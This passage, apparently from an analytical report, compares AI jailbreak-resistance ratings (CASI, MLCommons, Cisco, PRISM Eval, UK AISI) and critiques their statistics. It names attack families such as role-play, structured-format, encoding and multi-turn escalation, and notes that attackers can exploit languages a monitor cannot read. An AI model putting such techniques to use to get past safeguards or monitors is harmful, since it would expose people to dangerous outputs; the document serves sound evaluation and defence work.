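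The new version also replaces the single testing engine with several, initially from Deloitte Italy, PointGuard and Tumeryk. Each score will come with a "confidence index" based on how many engines contributed. As Catteddu describes it, the index would be the same whether three engines agreed or disagreed badly, so it isn't a confidence interval.

The testers must disclose when they score their own products or an affiliate's. Catteddu doesn't mention clients in the list of requirements, though CIO Influence reports that Tumeryk also offers RiskRubric assessments as a service.

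It isn't clear how often RiskRubric updates its scores. Sima promised a monthly refresh, while Cloud Security Alliance's *RiskRubric Overview* (2025) describes daily scoring.

### CASI and its monthly attacks

CalypsoAI launched the CalypsoAI Security Index (CASI) in early 2025. F5 later bought the company and renamed the index the Comprehensive AI Security Index. Scores run from 0 to 100, and a higher score means a safer model.

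CASI comes closest to answering Enkrypt's first two objections. It takes account of how much harm an attack could do, how complex the attack is, and how little effort is enough to break the model, rather than counting every successful attack equally. CalypsoAI gives the example of two models with the same attack success rate, where simple requests can break the first but only sophisticated attacks can break the second. The second model is safer, and CASI is designed to score it higher. But CASI combines susceptibility with severity, so when a score changes, a reader can't tell which of the two changed. F5 Labs, the company's research arm, publishes the leaderboard data but not the formula.

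The attacks also change. F5 Labs' *Introducing the CASI Leaderboards* reports more than 10,000 new attack prompts a month. In August 2025, CalypsoAI had AI agents write the whole set for the first time. The agents went through more than 3,000 publications, picked out about 300 possible techniques, proposed 20 to the human researchers, and wrote 10,000 prompts. The average score dropped by 12.5%.

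A developer can't prepare for next month's attacks by training on last month's, which is a real advantage over HarmBench. But it makes scores from different months hard to compare. F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* (2026) includes these results:

| Model | May 2026 | June | July | August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.32 | 93.63 | 92.54 | 97.40 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 92.37 | 77.58 | 81.13 | 93.18 |
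| GPT-5.4 Nano | 91.49 | 74.73 | 76.08 | 91.68 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 87.11 | 82.93 | 82.68 | 92.37 |

All four models, from three developers, scored lower in June and were back near or above their old scores by August. A change in the test is a much more likely explanation than three companies weakening and then repairing their models at the same time. NVIDIA's Nemotron-3 Ultra also rose, from 83.68 in July to 94.65 in August. Its weights (the numbers it learned in training) are public, so F5 could have tested an identical copy both times.

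F5's commentary nevertheless treats such changes as changes in the models. In June it described Qwen's models as "surrendering ten to eighteen points each", and in July it credited GPT-5.5 with a dramatic improvement for gaining 13 points. F5 (2026) advertises the index as a way to "reliably measure and compare the risk profiles" of popular models. The index may do that within one edition, but comparing scores across editions requires F5 to repeat a fixed set of attacks each month, so that readers can separate changes in the models from changes in the test. CalypsoAI did ask people who cite a score to note the version.

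A model may also score high because it is less capable. In September 2025 GPT-5 Nano scored 86.44, ahead of the larger GPT-5 Mini at 84.14 and the full GPT-5 at 82.34. According to CalypsoAI, small models often can't follow the logic of a complicated attack, so the attack fails.

F5 has a commercial interest too, since it sells red teaming. The main leaderboard shows only the ten best models, and CalypsoAI reserved details of each model's weaknesses for customers of its testing product. F5 also publishes a companion score for resistance to AI agents that attack in several steps. Claude Haiku 4.5's companion score was exactly 94.57 in eight monthly editions in a row, which suggests that F5 was carrying over an old result.

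### Comparing the ratings

Microsoft's documentation and the Alliance's articles don't list scores for individual models, so they can't be used to compare those two raters with others. GPT-4o is the only model with both a documented Enkrypt score and a CASI score, which is far too little to show whether Enkrypt and CASI agree. Its CASI score in September 2025 was middling, at 67.95. In Enkrypt's sample data, 8.53% of jailbreaks worked on it, which seems rather good, but its overall rating was only about 2.3 out of 5.

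An outside rating gives a better comparison. Lakera, another AI security company, published risk scores for 14 models in June 2025. Five of them also have CASI scores from that May or June:

| Model | CASI (higher is safer) | Lakera risk score (lower is safer) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95.12 | 23.86% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 88 | 31.54% |
| GPT-4o | 67 | 60.04% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 52 | 91.88% |
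| GPT-4.1 | 51 | 71.62% |

Spearman's rank correlation measures how well two orderings match, from −1 for exactly opposite to 1 for identical. With $n$ models and a difference of $d$ places for each, the formula is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{6 \times 2}{5 \times 24} = 0.9$$

Only Llama 4 Maverick and GPT-4.1 swap places between the CASI and Lakera rankings of the five models. If the two rankings were unrelated, they would match at least this closely about 4% of the time. This is decent evidence of agreement, but weaker than it looks, because much of the match comes from both raters putting Anthropic's two models first. The gaps between models also differ. Llama 4 Maverick and GPT-4.1 are one point apart on CASI and 20 points apart on Lakera's scale, so a cut-off could easily separate them in one rating and not in the other.

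CASI agrees less well with Stanford's HarmBench results. Four models have a score from both in autumn 2025, too few for a useful correlation:

| Model | CASI | HarmBench in HELM Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95.86 | 0.92 |
| GPT-5 | 80.31 | 0.98 |
| Grok 4 | 76.06 | 0.40 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 72.60 | 0.47 |

GPT-5 was the best of the four on HarmBench but 15 points behind Claude on CASI. Both results could be right, since a model can be excellent at refusing plain requests and less good at spotting disguised ones. Grok 4's results are harder to explain, because a model that complies with plain requests hardly needs jailbreaking, yet Grok 4 scored only four points below GPT-5 on CASI. Two months earlier its CASI score had been 3.32, the lowest CalypsoAI had recorded, which fits the HarmBench result much better. xAI may have strengthened the model's safeguards in between, and Stanford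 may have tested it before that happened, but we can't tell from the name "Grok 4" alone.

Small score differences can also change how closely scorecards agree on the best models. *Anthropic takes 8 spots in top 10 most secure LLMs*, a summary of Cisco's leaderboard, reports the positions of five models that were also in CASI's top ten in early 2026. CASI's January edition ranks the five in the same order, giving a correlation of 1. With the March edition, the correlation drops to 0.6 only because Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, less than 1.5 points apart, swapped places.

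F5 offers some further evidence that CASI measures something real. F5 Labs' *Adversarial Tales* (2026) describes research in which a type of attack that hides harmful material in a story worked 35% of the time on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 94% of the time on Qwen3 Max. F5 points out that the models that resisted best are also at the top of CASI. But it doesn't give a correlation, and it added the attack to its own tests that month, so later CASI scores aren't an independent check.

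The raters thus agree fairly well when the gaps are large. Among the latest flagship models in July 2026, CASI scores ranged from 93.08 for Claude Sonnet 5 to 16.25 for Grok 4.3, a gap far larger than the monthly swings. But a buyer shouldn't assume that a developer's next model will score similarly. In a later edition of F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*, Grok 4.7 High ranked third with 93.31.

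## MLCommons' five jailbreak resistance grades

MLCommons publishes the grade cut-offs and the judge's error rates for its jailbreak benchmark, so an outsider can work out how far to trust a grade. Skyhigh doesn't publish the cut-offs for its bands, and Enkrypt doesn't publish its judge's error rates. MLCommons released a draft of the benchmark, version 0.5, in October 2025 and planned version 1.0 for early 2026. In February 2026 it instead released version 0.7, a scheme for sorting attacks by how they work, which MLCommons (2026) described as "not a Benchmark release". Version 1.0 followed in October 2026. It uses the same five grades as version 0.5 but covers far fewer systems.

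### Each request with and without an attack

The draft starts from 1,200 harmful requests, called seed prompts, in 12 hazard categories such as hate, privacy and violent crime. They come from the public part of AILuminate, MLCommons' existing safety benchmark. The test has two rounds:

1. MLCommons sends each seed prompt to the system unchanged. The judge labels each response violating or non-violating under AILuminate's safety standard.
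2. A program rewrites every seed prompt with every attack in the set. MLCommons sends all the rewritten prompts to the same system, and the same judge labels the responses.

In both rounds the judge sees the original request next to the response. All the attacks are static single messages. The draft leaves out attacks in which a program searches for the text most likely to break a particular model.

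The benchmark's key metric, according to MLCommons' *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement*, is the **resilience gap**:

$$\text{resilience gap} = \text{safe rate without attack} - \text{safe rate under attack}$$

A system that responds safely to 90% of the plain requests and 70% of the attacked ones has a gap of 20 percentage points. The gap is useful because a violation rate under attack doesn't show how much the attacks contributed. A model that gives unsafe answers to 30% of attacked prompts might have given most of those answers without the attacks.

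A small gap isn't necessarily good, though. A model that complied with every plain request would have a gap of zero, because there would be no refusals for an attack to overcome. Goel and colleagues treat the gap as the main result but report both safe rates with it.

### Grades relative to a reference system

The grade depends on the system's violation rate, the share of its responses that the judge labels violating. MLCommons divides this rate by that of a reference system. In the draft, the reference was a fairly small open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) that performed well at ordinary tasks.

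| Grade | Violation rate compared with the reference | Violation rate in version 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | No comparison: 0.1% or less | Up to 0.1% |
| Very good | Up to 0.5 times | Up to 7.7% |
| Good | Between 0.5 and 1.5 times | 7.7% to 23.1% |
| Fair | From 1.5 to just under 3 times | 23.1% to 46.3% |
| Poor | 3 times or more | 46.3% or more |

The percentages in the last column come from MLCommons' results page, *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*, and imply that the reference system's rate was about 15.4%. Only the top grade has a fixed threshold, which MLCommons calls its "current ideal goal".

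Each system gets a safety grade for the plain requests and a jailbreak grade for the attacked ones. Both grades use the reference system's violation rate on plain requests as the baseline. The reference system therefore gets "good" for safety by definition, but it can get a lower grade for jailbreak resistance.

Because four of the five grades are relative, a grade can change when nothing about the system has. Suppose a system's violation rate is 20%, and MLCommons grades it against different references:

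| Reference's violation rate | Ratio | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 0.44 | Very good |
| 15.4% | 1.3 | Good |
| 10% | 2.0 | Fair |
| 6% | 3.3 | Poor |

A hosting company's business decision may have affected the grades in version 1.0, where the reference is the small system with the second-lowest violation rate on plain requests. MLCommons selected ten systems, aiming for five small and five large, but two dropped out when the company hosting them changed its catalogue, leaving five large and three small. If the missing two were small, as seems likely from the intended split, including them would have either lowered the reference's violation rate or left it unchanged. A lower rate would have made some of the other systems' grades worse.

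### Results for 39 systems in 2025

Goel and colleagues took the 100 highest-ranked open-weight models on a popular leaderboard and tested as many as they could get running quickly. They tested 39 text models, which they didn't name.

The average safe rate fell from 79.89% without attacks to 60.07% under attack, a drop of about 19.8 points. The average violation rate rose from 1.3 to 2.6 times the reference's rate, or from "good" to "fair". All 39 systems did worse under attack, and 35 received a lower grade for jailbreak resistance than for safety, 29 by one grade and six by two. Three systems were graded "very good" for safety, but none got above "good" under attack.

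Under jailbreak attacks, the share of safe responses fell most for hate, from 88.90% to 63.19%, and least for sexual content, from 59.28% to 52.87%. Sexual content had the lowest safe rate of the 12 hazards without attacks, so there were fewer refusals to overcome. That only partly explains its smaller fall, because it also lost a smaller proportion of its initial safe responses than hate did (11% compared with 29%).

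Results varied much more by attack than by hazard. All but one attack cut at least one system's safe rate by more than 30 points, but for nearly every attack, at least one system responded more safely than it did to the plain requests. Since every attack counts equally, adding a few weak ones to the set would improve every system's score. Goel and colleagues accept that the results "depend critically on the choice of tactics". MLCommons, like Enkrypt, keeps its attacks secret, so the public can't check whether the mix is realistic.

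### Whether relative grading cancels the judge's mistakes

The draft's judge was a single language model with detailed instructions. The error rates mentioned earlier, 17.1% for missed violations and 29.7% for false alarms, come from 921 labelled items. MLCommons had tested five candidates, and each of the others had a higher rate of at least one type of error. One missed only 11.4% of violations but flagged 75.9% of safe responses, while another missed 84.8% of violations but flagged only 1.3% of safe responses.

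In its Q&A on the draft, MLCommons describes the error rates as "not yet suitable for high-stakes decisions". Goel and colleagues still consider the grades meaningful, arguing that the judge's signal is stable and that the grading has a "noise-compensating structure". The judge also makes mistakes about the reference system, so dividing one system's violation rate by the other's should remove much of the error.

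This works for missed violations. If the judge misses a fifth of them for every system, both rates shrink by a fifth and the ratio stays the same. It doesn't work for false alarms, because they add to both rates. Take a judge that catches 80% of violations and wrongly flags 10% of safe responses:

| | Reference | Tested system | Ratio | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True violation rate | 5% | 20% | 4.0 | Poor |
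| Measured, with missed violations only | 4% | 16% | 4.0 | Poor |
| Measured, with false alarms as well | 13.5% | 24% | 1.8 | Fair |

False alarms pull every ratio towards 1, the middle of the "good" band, so systems look more alike than they are. The order of the systems doesn't change as long as the judge's error rates are the same for every system. The noise argument is therefore reasonable for a ranking but much weaker for the grades.

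False alarms also make an "excellent" grade nearly impossible to get. If the judge wrongly flags more than one safe response in 1,000, even a system that never produces a violation will usually miss the threshold.

With that many false alarms, no system should have a measured violation rate below 29.7%. But the 39 systems averaged 20.1% on plain requests, so the judge must have raised fewer false alarms there. This is probably because MLCommons measured the judge's errors on attacked prompts, which produce stranger responses that are harder to judge. If the judge flags more safe responses in the attack round than in the plain round, some of the 19.8-point gap comes from the judge instead of the attacks.

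Version 1.0 has the same inconsistency in a stronger form. Its judge wrongly flagged 37.9% of the safe responses in the labelled set and missed 16.4% of the violations. At that false alarm rate, it should have flagged about 37.9% of responses under attack even if all of them were safe, but the average violation rate it reported was 18.65%. This time, the error rates and the violation rate all come from attacked prompts. The benchmark's systems may have refused more often than the systems in the labelled set, and plain refusals are easy to judge. If so, the judge wrongly flags more responses from a system that gives long, careful, safe answers than from one that just refuses, and dividing by the reference's rate won't correct for that.

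Maple and colleagues concede part of this, writing that relative grading absorbs error common to all systems but not error that varies with the length and format of the response. The labelled set is also limited, with 859 responses to attacks on just 15 seed prompts. Nine people labelled the first 40 responses and mostly agreed on which were violations, but only one person labelled each of the rest.

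In February, MLCommons had warned that overall error rates can hide blind spots, and recommended checking the judge separately on each family of attacks. Version 1.0 soon had such a problem. It includes twelve attacks, but Maple and colleagues had to leave one out of the results because of a limitation of the judge. That was the only attack in its category, so the results don't cover that category.

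### Version 1.0 and its named systems

Version 1.0 names the systems it tested. Maple and colleagues ranked open-weight models by recent downloads and took at most one from each developer in each size class. Eight models completed the test, three small ones with up to 31 billion parameters and five larger ones. One author works at Google DeepMind and two of the eight models are Google's, but selecting by downloads left little room for favouritism.

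The new version has 264 seed prompts, down from 1,200, with 24 for each of 11 hazards. To choose them, Maple and colleagues ran about 12,000 requests through 12 systems. They kept requests that got an unsafe response from at least two systems, then favoured those that most systems handled safely. Two reviewers picked the final 24 per hazard. This selection leaves plenty of safe responses for an attack to turn unsafe, but it also means that the violation rate on requests without an attack doesn't estimate how a system handles harmful requests in general.

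The judge now works in stages. It checks for a refusal, decodes the response if necessary, and then gives it two scores from 0 to 2, one for treating the harmful behaviour as acceptable and one for giving practical help with it. For most hazards, a 2 on either score makes the response a violation, even if it condemns a crime before explaining how to commit it.

The average violation rate rose from 11.08% without attacks to 18.65% with them, a gap of 7.57 points. That is well under half the 2025 gap, but the drop doesn't show that models have become safer, since the systems, requests, attacks and judge all changed. The three small systems had an average gap of about 21 points, close to the 2025 figure, which implies an average gap of about zero for the five large systems, given the overall average.

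The hazards also came out in a different order:

| Hazard | Violations without attack | Violations under attack | Gap | Gap in version 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | 1.56% | 16.67% | 15.11 | 19.33 |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 3.65% | 17.85% | 14.20 | 23.51 |
| Hate | 17.71% | 21.79% | 4.08 | 25.71 |
| Sexual content | 20.31% | 17.67% | −2.64 | 6.41 |

Violent crimes and indiscriminate weapons had the largest gaps because systems almost always handled the plain requests safely, which Maple and colleagues explain left the most refusal behaviour for an attack to bypass. Hate went from the largest gap in the draft to one of the smallest. Sexual content had the smallest gap both times, though its negative value this time could easily be chance. Each rate without attack comes from only 192 responses (24 prompts on eight systems), and the 95% Wilson interval for 20.31% runs from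 about 15% to 27%.

As in the draft, the average hides large differences between attacks. Role-play and template attacks produced violations 35.7% of the time, and attacks that put the request inside a structured format 32.8% of the time. Four other categories, including encoding tricks, produced them only 12% to 15% of the time, barely more often than the plain requests. An attacker would use the methods that work, so the 18.65% average understates the success rate that even a casual attacker could expect.

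Three of the large systems, Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6, had negative gaps, which means that they gave fewer unsafe responses under attack than without it. Maple and colleagues offer three explanations and can't yet tell which is right:

- The model may not have understood the disguised request.
- The judge may not have understood a disguised response.
- The model may have recognised the form of a jailbreak and refused for that reason.

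Only the last would be a real strength, and it has a drawback if the model also refuses harmless prompts that look like jailbreaks.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro is easy to jailbreak despite its negative gap. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026), from the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI, reported that low-skill attackers got past the model's safeguards 98% to 100% of the time in every high-risk area tested. One publicly known jailbreak for the previous DeepSeek model still worked unchanged. MLCommons averages over a fixed set of attacks, so the average can hide one that nearly always works among ten that don't, and the set may not include that attack at all.

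### Why the grade isn't a risk assessment

Goel and colleagues state that the draft's grade is not intended as an assessment of risk. They point out that an attacker needs to succeed only once, so any violation rate above zero could represent nearly the same risk. This is a bit too strong, because a system that fails once in 10,000 attempts takes an attacker more time to break than one that fails every third time, and allows more chances to detect the attack. But it does apply to neighbouring grades. In the draft, a system with a 20% violation rate would get a "good" and one with a 30% rate a "fair", though an attacker with a handful of prompts would probably get through either.

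Like Enkrypt's main risk score, the grade also ignores how serious each violation is.

Both versions test text systems only in English and only with single messages, the same limitation that Cisco criticised in HarmBench. They also cover only open-weight models, so closed models such as Claude and Gemini, which many cloud services use, have no grade. Maple and colleagues left closed models out because some providers' terms forbid adversarial testing, and because sending the prompts to a provider could expose them. They plan to add closed models in a later version. The next version, 1.1, should have a better judge, a larger labelled set and seed prompts from AILuminate's private collection.

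### Use in an ISO/IEC 42001 management system

MLCommons also designed the benchmark for companies that follow ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems. Such a system consists of a company's policies, responsibilities and records for controlling how it builds or uses AI. Goel and colleagues describe how companies could use test results in the systematic process the standard calls for.

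A company would first set a maximum acceptable resilience gap for each hazard. It would run the benchmark before release and add safeguards for any hazard whose gap exceeded the maximum. It would then record which safeguards it chose and why in the Statement of Applicability, and test again. A model update or a new class of attack would trigger another test. For auditors, the company would keep the benchmark version, the judge's settings, and a log of prompts and responses.

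The record-keeping would help a cloud customer too, because a result with a date, a model version and a known judge is much easier to interpret than a band in a registry. But a limit on the gap alone could favor a less safe system. With a 10-point limit, a system that is safe 60% of the time without attacks and 55% with them would pass, while one that is safe 98% of the time without attacks and 85% with them would fail, even though it is safer in both rounds. The company should also limit the violation rate under attack.

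Limits for individual hazards also need more data than version 1.0 collects. With 24 plain requests per hazard, one response changes a system's safe rate for that hazard by about 4 points. Two mistakes by the judge could change it by about 8 points, which is most of a 10-point limit.

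## How ratings change when attackers keep trying

Each attack in MLCommons' benchmark is one prepared message. A real attacker who gets a refusal can reword the request, lead up to it gradually, or try again. Cisco, the evaluation company PRISM Eval and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) have all measured how well such persistence works, but in different units. Cisco reports a success rate, PRISM Eval an average number of attempts, and AISI the time its experts needed.

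### Cisco's two success rates for each model

In May 2026 Cisco published two attack success rates for each of 15 closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI, all tested as bare models. It counts Grok 4.1 Fast as two models, one with reasoning on and one with it off. For the single-turn rate, Cisco sent each model 2,006 separate adversarial prompts and took one reply to each. For the multi-turn rate, the attacker could adapt during a conversation. Cisco made 6,986 of these attacks in 1,456 conversations, or about 466 attacks in 97 conversations per model.

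Cisco sells AI security products, including AI Defense. In its summary of the study, Cisco concludes that if no model is safe on its own against a persistent attacker, companies need guardrails and monitoring outside the model. That is sensible, but Cisco didn't test any system with guardrails, so its results don't show how much guardrails help. Amy Chang, its head of AI threat research, claims only that they "attenuate risk but do not eliminate it" (Help Net Security, *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds*).

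These are the rates for ten of the models, starting with the lowest single-turn rate. The single-turn figure for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from SiliconANGLE (2026).

| Model | Single-turn ASR | Multi-turn ASR | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% | +8.97 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% | +21.94 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.6% | 16.20% | +12.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.74% | 23.50% | +18.76 |
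| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% | +55.25 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98% | 43.47% | +19.49 |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% | −26.16 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% | +54.15 |
| Nova Lite | 63.61% | 28.87% | −34.74 |
| Nova Micro | 64.91% | 30.85% | −34.06 |

In multi-turn conversations, attacks on GPT-5.4 worked more than twice as often as attacks on Claude Opus 4.5. A buyer who saw only the single-turn rates, which are half a point apart, would think the two models were about equally safe. Gemini 3 Pro looks much safer than Nova Lite in the single-turn test but much less safe in the multi-turn test.

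Cisco concludes that the two tests rank the models differently. The rank correlation between the two columns is only 0.47, compared with 0.9 for the CASI and Lakera scores. Adding the other three Claude models would raise it to roughly 0.6, because they all have single-turn rates below 4% and multi-turn rates of about 13%. But most of the disagreement comes from Amazon's three Nova models. Without them, the correlation for the remaining seven is 0.86. Among the other four developers' models, those that resisted single-message attacks better than their rivals usually also did so in conversations, although attacks succeeded considerably more often in conversations.

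Persistence can't easily explain the Nova results. An attacker could open a conversation with the same prompt that worked in the single-turn test, so having more messages shouldn't make success less likely. The two tests probably differ in some other way, such as which requests they contain. In the single-turn test, attacks worked most often for hate speech, profanity and specialised advice. The Nova models might be lax about those topics and stricter about the ones in the conversations. If so, the gaps for the other models also reflect both persistence and different requests, and nobody can tell from the published rates how much each contributes.

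### What the multi-turn rate counts

Cisco's headline multi-turn rate is the share of attacks that worked, and a conversation contains nearly five attacks on average. An attacker who needs only one success per conversation could therefore succeed more often than the rate suggests. For Claude Opus 4.5, 11.16% is about 52 successful attacks. The attacker could have got through in anywhere from about 11% of conversations, if the successes were concentrated in a few, to 54%, if each happened in a different one.

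Small differences in the multi-turn rate mean little. Claude Opus 4.5's rate has a 95% Wilson interval of about 9% to 14%, which includes the rates of five other models. The real uncertainty is larger, because attacks within one conversation aren't independent. Cisco also warns against reading much into small differences in rank.

Cisco sorted the multi-turn attacks into five strategies. The success rate depended far more on the model than on the strategy. Averaged over all the models, it ranged from 20.04% for gradual escalation to 29.89% for role-play, but within every strategy, the most and least resistant models were at least 79 points apart.

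The results by topic are based on too few attacks to use for choosing a model. Each model faced only five attacks on most topics, so one more success raises its rate by 20 percentage points. Pooled over all 15 models, the rates ranged from 3.70% for bomb threats to 61.33% for murder, but even these are based on only 54 and 75 attacks, respectively.

Cisco chose its prompts partly for their high success rates, so none of its rates estimate how often an ordinary attacker would succeed. It also took the success and failure labels from its existing data without rechecking them, and it doesn't report how often those labels are wrong.

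The comparison between the two versions of Grok 4.1 Fast avoids most of these problems, because Cisco ran the same tests on the same model and changed one setting. Turning reasoning on cut the multi-turn rate from 88.30% to 43.47%. A cloud service could use either setting, and its customers normally couldn't tell which. A registry that rates services by model name would give the service the same band with either setting.

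### The proposal to review large gaps

Cisco proposes that companies manually review any model whose single-turn and multi-turn rates differ by more than 15 percentage points. Eight of the 15 models in its own data exceed that threshold: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.2, both versions of Grok 4.1 Fast, and the three Nova models.

This is a reasonable way to find models for which one rate is a poor guide to the other, but not to find unsafe models. It flags Nova 2 Lite, which had the lowest multi-turn rate, and passes Claude Opus 4.6, whose multi-turn rate was twice as high. A company would also need to set a limit on the rates themselves, as with MLCommons' resilience gap.

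Chance can also move a model across the limit of 15. With about 466 multi-turn attacks per model, the gap for GPT-5.2 or Claude Opus 4.6 has a margin of error of about 4 points. In another run, GPT-5.2's gap of 18.76 could have been below 15, and Claude Opus 4.6's gap of 12.6 could have been above it.

Cisco also proposes that developers publish a success rate for each of the five strategies whenever they release a model. It proposes that companies hold back a release if the success rates of the most effective attack types rise by more than 3 points, a threshold it chose because it exceeds the sampling error of all the single-turn rates in the study. Both proposals would help a buyer, since a model with a good average can still be weak against one strategy.

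### Whether the pattern is general

Cisco had previously tested eight open-weight models and found that multi-turn attacks worked two to ten times as often as single-turn ones. The highest multi-turn success rate was 92.78%, on Mistral Large-2. Cisco argues that the two studies together show a structural weakness in current models, whether or not their weights are public. Every model failed some multi-turn attacks, which supports this claim well. But Amazon's models don't fit the stronger claim that conversations are always more dangerous than single messages.

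Cisco also suggests that the gap tends to be wider for developers whose public statements emphasise capability, and narrower for those that emphasise safety. This is only an impression, because the newer study covers just five developers and what each one emphasises is a matter of judgement.

*A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) tested two newer models with four families of automated attack on 7,826 harmful requests, and its findings agree with Cisco's main result. Both models resisted most of the attacks, and most of the attacks that succeeded were adaptive. Static disguises almost never worked, so a rater who used only those would have found almost nothing wrong with either model.

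### PRISM Eval's count of attempts

An automated attacker can keep revising its attacks for as long as somebody pays for it, so success rates can stop distinguishing between models. In 2025, PRISM Eval published a leaderboard of 41 models, which it had attacked with a program named the Behavior Elicitation Tool. The accompanying technical report, *LLM Robustness Leaderboard v1* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Feuillade-Montixi and colleagues, 2025), reports that the program reached a 100% success rate on 37 of the 41 models, but that the average number of attempts it needed varied more than 300-fold between models.

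Those models are now old, but the reason for counting attempts still holds. Suppose the program needs two attempts on average to jailbreak one model and 600 to jailbreak another. If it can make many thousands of attempts, it will eventually succeed with every request on both, and both models will get a success rate of 100%. The success rate records only whether the attacker eventually succeeded, so it can't distinguish the two models, even though the average number of attempts differs by a factor of 300.

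The same thing happens at the low end of the scale when the attacker gives up too soon. If a tester sends 100 requests and allows one attempt at each, a model that takes 600 attempts to break on average will most likely score 0%, and so will one that takes 6,000. A success rate separates models well only when the number of attempts allowed is near the number they take to break. Testers can't know that number in advance, and it differs between models, so no single limit suits a whole leaderboard.

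OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) avoids this problem by reporting a rate at several limits. Its jailbreak test uses attackers that probe, adapt and escalate over a conversation, and OpenAI plots how often the model withstands them at different "attacker budgets". The plot shows how well the model resists a casual attacker and how quickly its resistance declines as the budget grows. OpenAI calls the results "directional rather than definitive", and they are for the model without the extra safeguards it has in production.

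OpenAI also notes that results vary more at high budgets, because both the model and the judge have to be right about every scenario. The judge's mistakes can seriously distort any count of attempts. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless response in 100, a program that stops at its first success will stop after about 100 attempts on average, even against a model that can't be jailbroken, so no model can appear to need more than that. At the 29.7% false-alarm rate MLCommons reported for its draft, that limit would be between three and four attempts. Apparent successes therefore need rechecking. In the study of Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, a panel of three judge models did this by majority vote.

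A count of attempts has other limits too:

- It belongs to one attacker. A better program, or a person with a new idea, might need 5 attempts where PRISM Eval's needed 600.
- When the attacker never succeeds with some requests, as on four of PRISM Eval's models, the tester knows only that the number is higher than the number of attempts made. Any average for such a model depends on how the tester treats those requests.
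- An attempt can be one short message or a conversation of 20, so two raters' counts may not measure the same amount of work. FAR.AI avoids this by estimating the cost of a reliable jailbreak in dollars.

For a hosted model, the number of attempts also affects the attacker's chance of getting caught. In its system card for GPT-5.5, OpenAI describes reviewing accounts that reach certain cyber-risk thresholds, and sometimes restricting or banning them. An attacker who needs two attempts will probably finish before anyone notices, while 600 attempts give the provider many more chances to detect the attack, though the attacker can spread them over several accounts. An attacker who runs an open-weight model on their own computers has no account that a provider could ban.

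### AISI's expert hours

The UK government set up AISI in 2023 to study the risks of advanced AI. Its red team attacks models in cooperation with their developers and reports the weaknesses it finds so that the developers can fix them. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, AISI reported finding a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested.

AISI counts a jailbreak as universal only if it works across a range of malicious requests and produces answers nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards. Xander Davies, who leads the red team, compares a universal jailbreak to a recipe that an attacker can reuse throughout a project that takes many exchanges with the model (Davies, 2025, in *State of Jailbreaks*).

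If every system can be jailbroken, recording only whether an attack succeeded doesn't help compare them. PRISM Eval had the same problem with a 100% success rate. AISI instead records how long its experts needed. Its main example compares two models released six months apart, both tested on requests for help with biological misuse. The older one took 10 minutes, because a publicly known attack worked on it. The newer one took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and the team had to develop a new attack. The two attacks ended up working about equally well. AISI expects that a novice would need far longer.

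Resistance to jailbreaks has improved mainly on the few subjects where developers have concentrated their strongest safeguards, such as separate programs that watch for dangerous content. According to AISI, some of these programs cover only one category of request. Davies gives the example of a model that took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm. Subjects with few innocent uses are also easier to defend, since blocking them inconveniences fewer people. Even within a defended category, models answered some malicious requests without any jailbreak.

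The developer also makes a large difference. Davies reports times from about 30 minutes to about five hours among recent models from different companies. Open-weight models are quick to jailbreak because anyone with the weights can easily remove the trained refusals and switch off any monitoring. Their developers also can't fix a weakness in copies that people have already downloaded.

A single rating depends on what the tester asked about. The same model could correctly be rated at seven hours if the tester asked about pathogens, and at 10 minutes if the tester asked about something else, such as fraud. A bank has more reason to care about fraud, for which the published expert times are much shorter.

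### Whether more capable models resist better

AISI found only a weak relationship between how capable a model is and how well it resists jailbreaks, although a buyer might expect newer, more capable models to be better at recognising what an attacker is up to. It compared models' scores on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, with how well they resisted attacks in a public competition that it ran with the security company Gray Swan AI (R² = 0.097).

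A straight-line relationship with capability accounted for just under 10% of the variation in resistance (R²), which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.31. Davies describes a slight upward trend. A tester would need about 40 models to be confident that a correlation of this size wasn't zero. The data are success rates from the competition rather than expert hours, so they don't directly show how capability affects the time an expert needs.

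According to AISI, resistance depends mostly on how much effort a developer puts into safeguards. Greater capability can help the attacker. If a model can process a language or code that the program monitoring it can't, the attacker can use it to get past the monitor. In Cisco's study, multi-turn attacks on the flagship GPT-5.4 worked 24.68% of the time, about twice as often as on its smaller versions, Mini (12.18%) and Nano (12.61%).

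Cisco cites a meta-analysis by Ren and colleagues, who found that more capable models tend to resist static attacks better, but that capability is much less related to resistance to adaptive attacks. If that is right, a rater that uses only static attacks may partly be ranking models by capability, and a high score would be poor evidence that the developer had worked on safeguards.

### AISI's results in 2026

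The clearest figure from 2026 comes from OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5, which reports that AISI's experts took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for malicious cyber requests. It worked on every such request OpenAI had supplied, including in long tasks where the model acts as an agent. OpenAI then changed the safeguards several times, but AISI couldn't check the final version because the copy it received had a configuration problem. The six-hour figure therefore applies to an earlier version than the one OpenAI released, and nobody has published a time for the released version.

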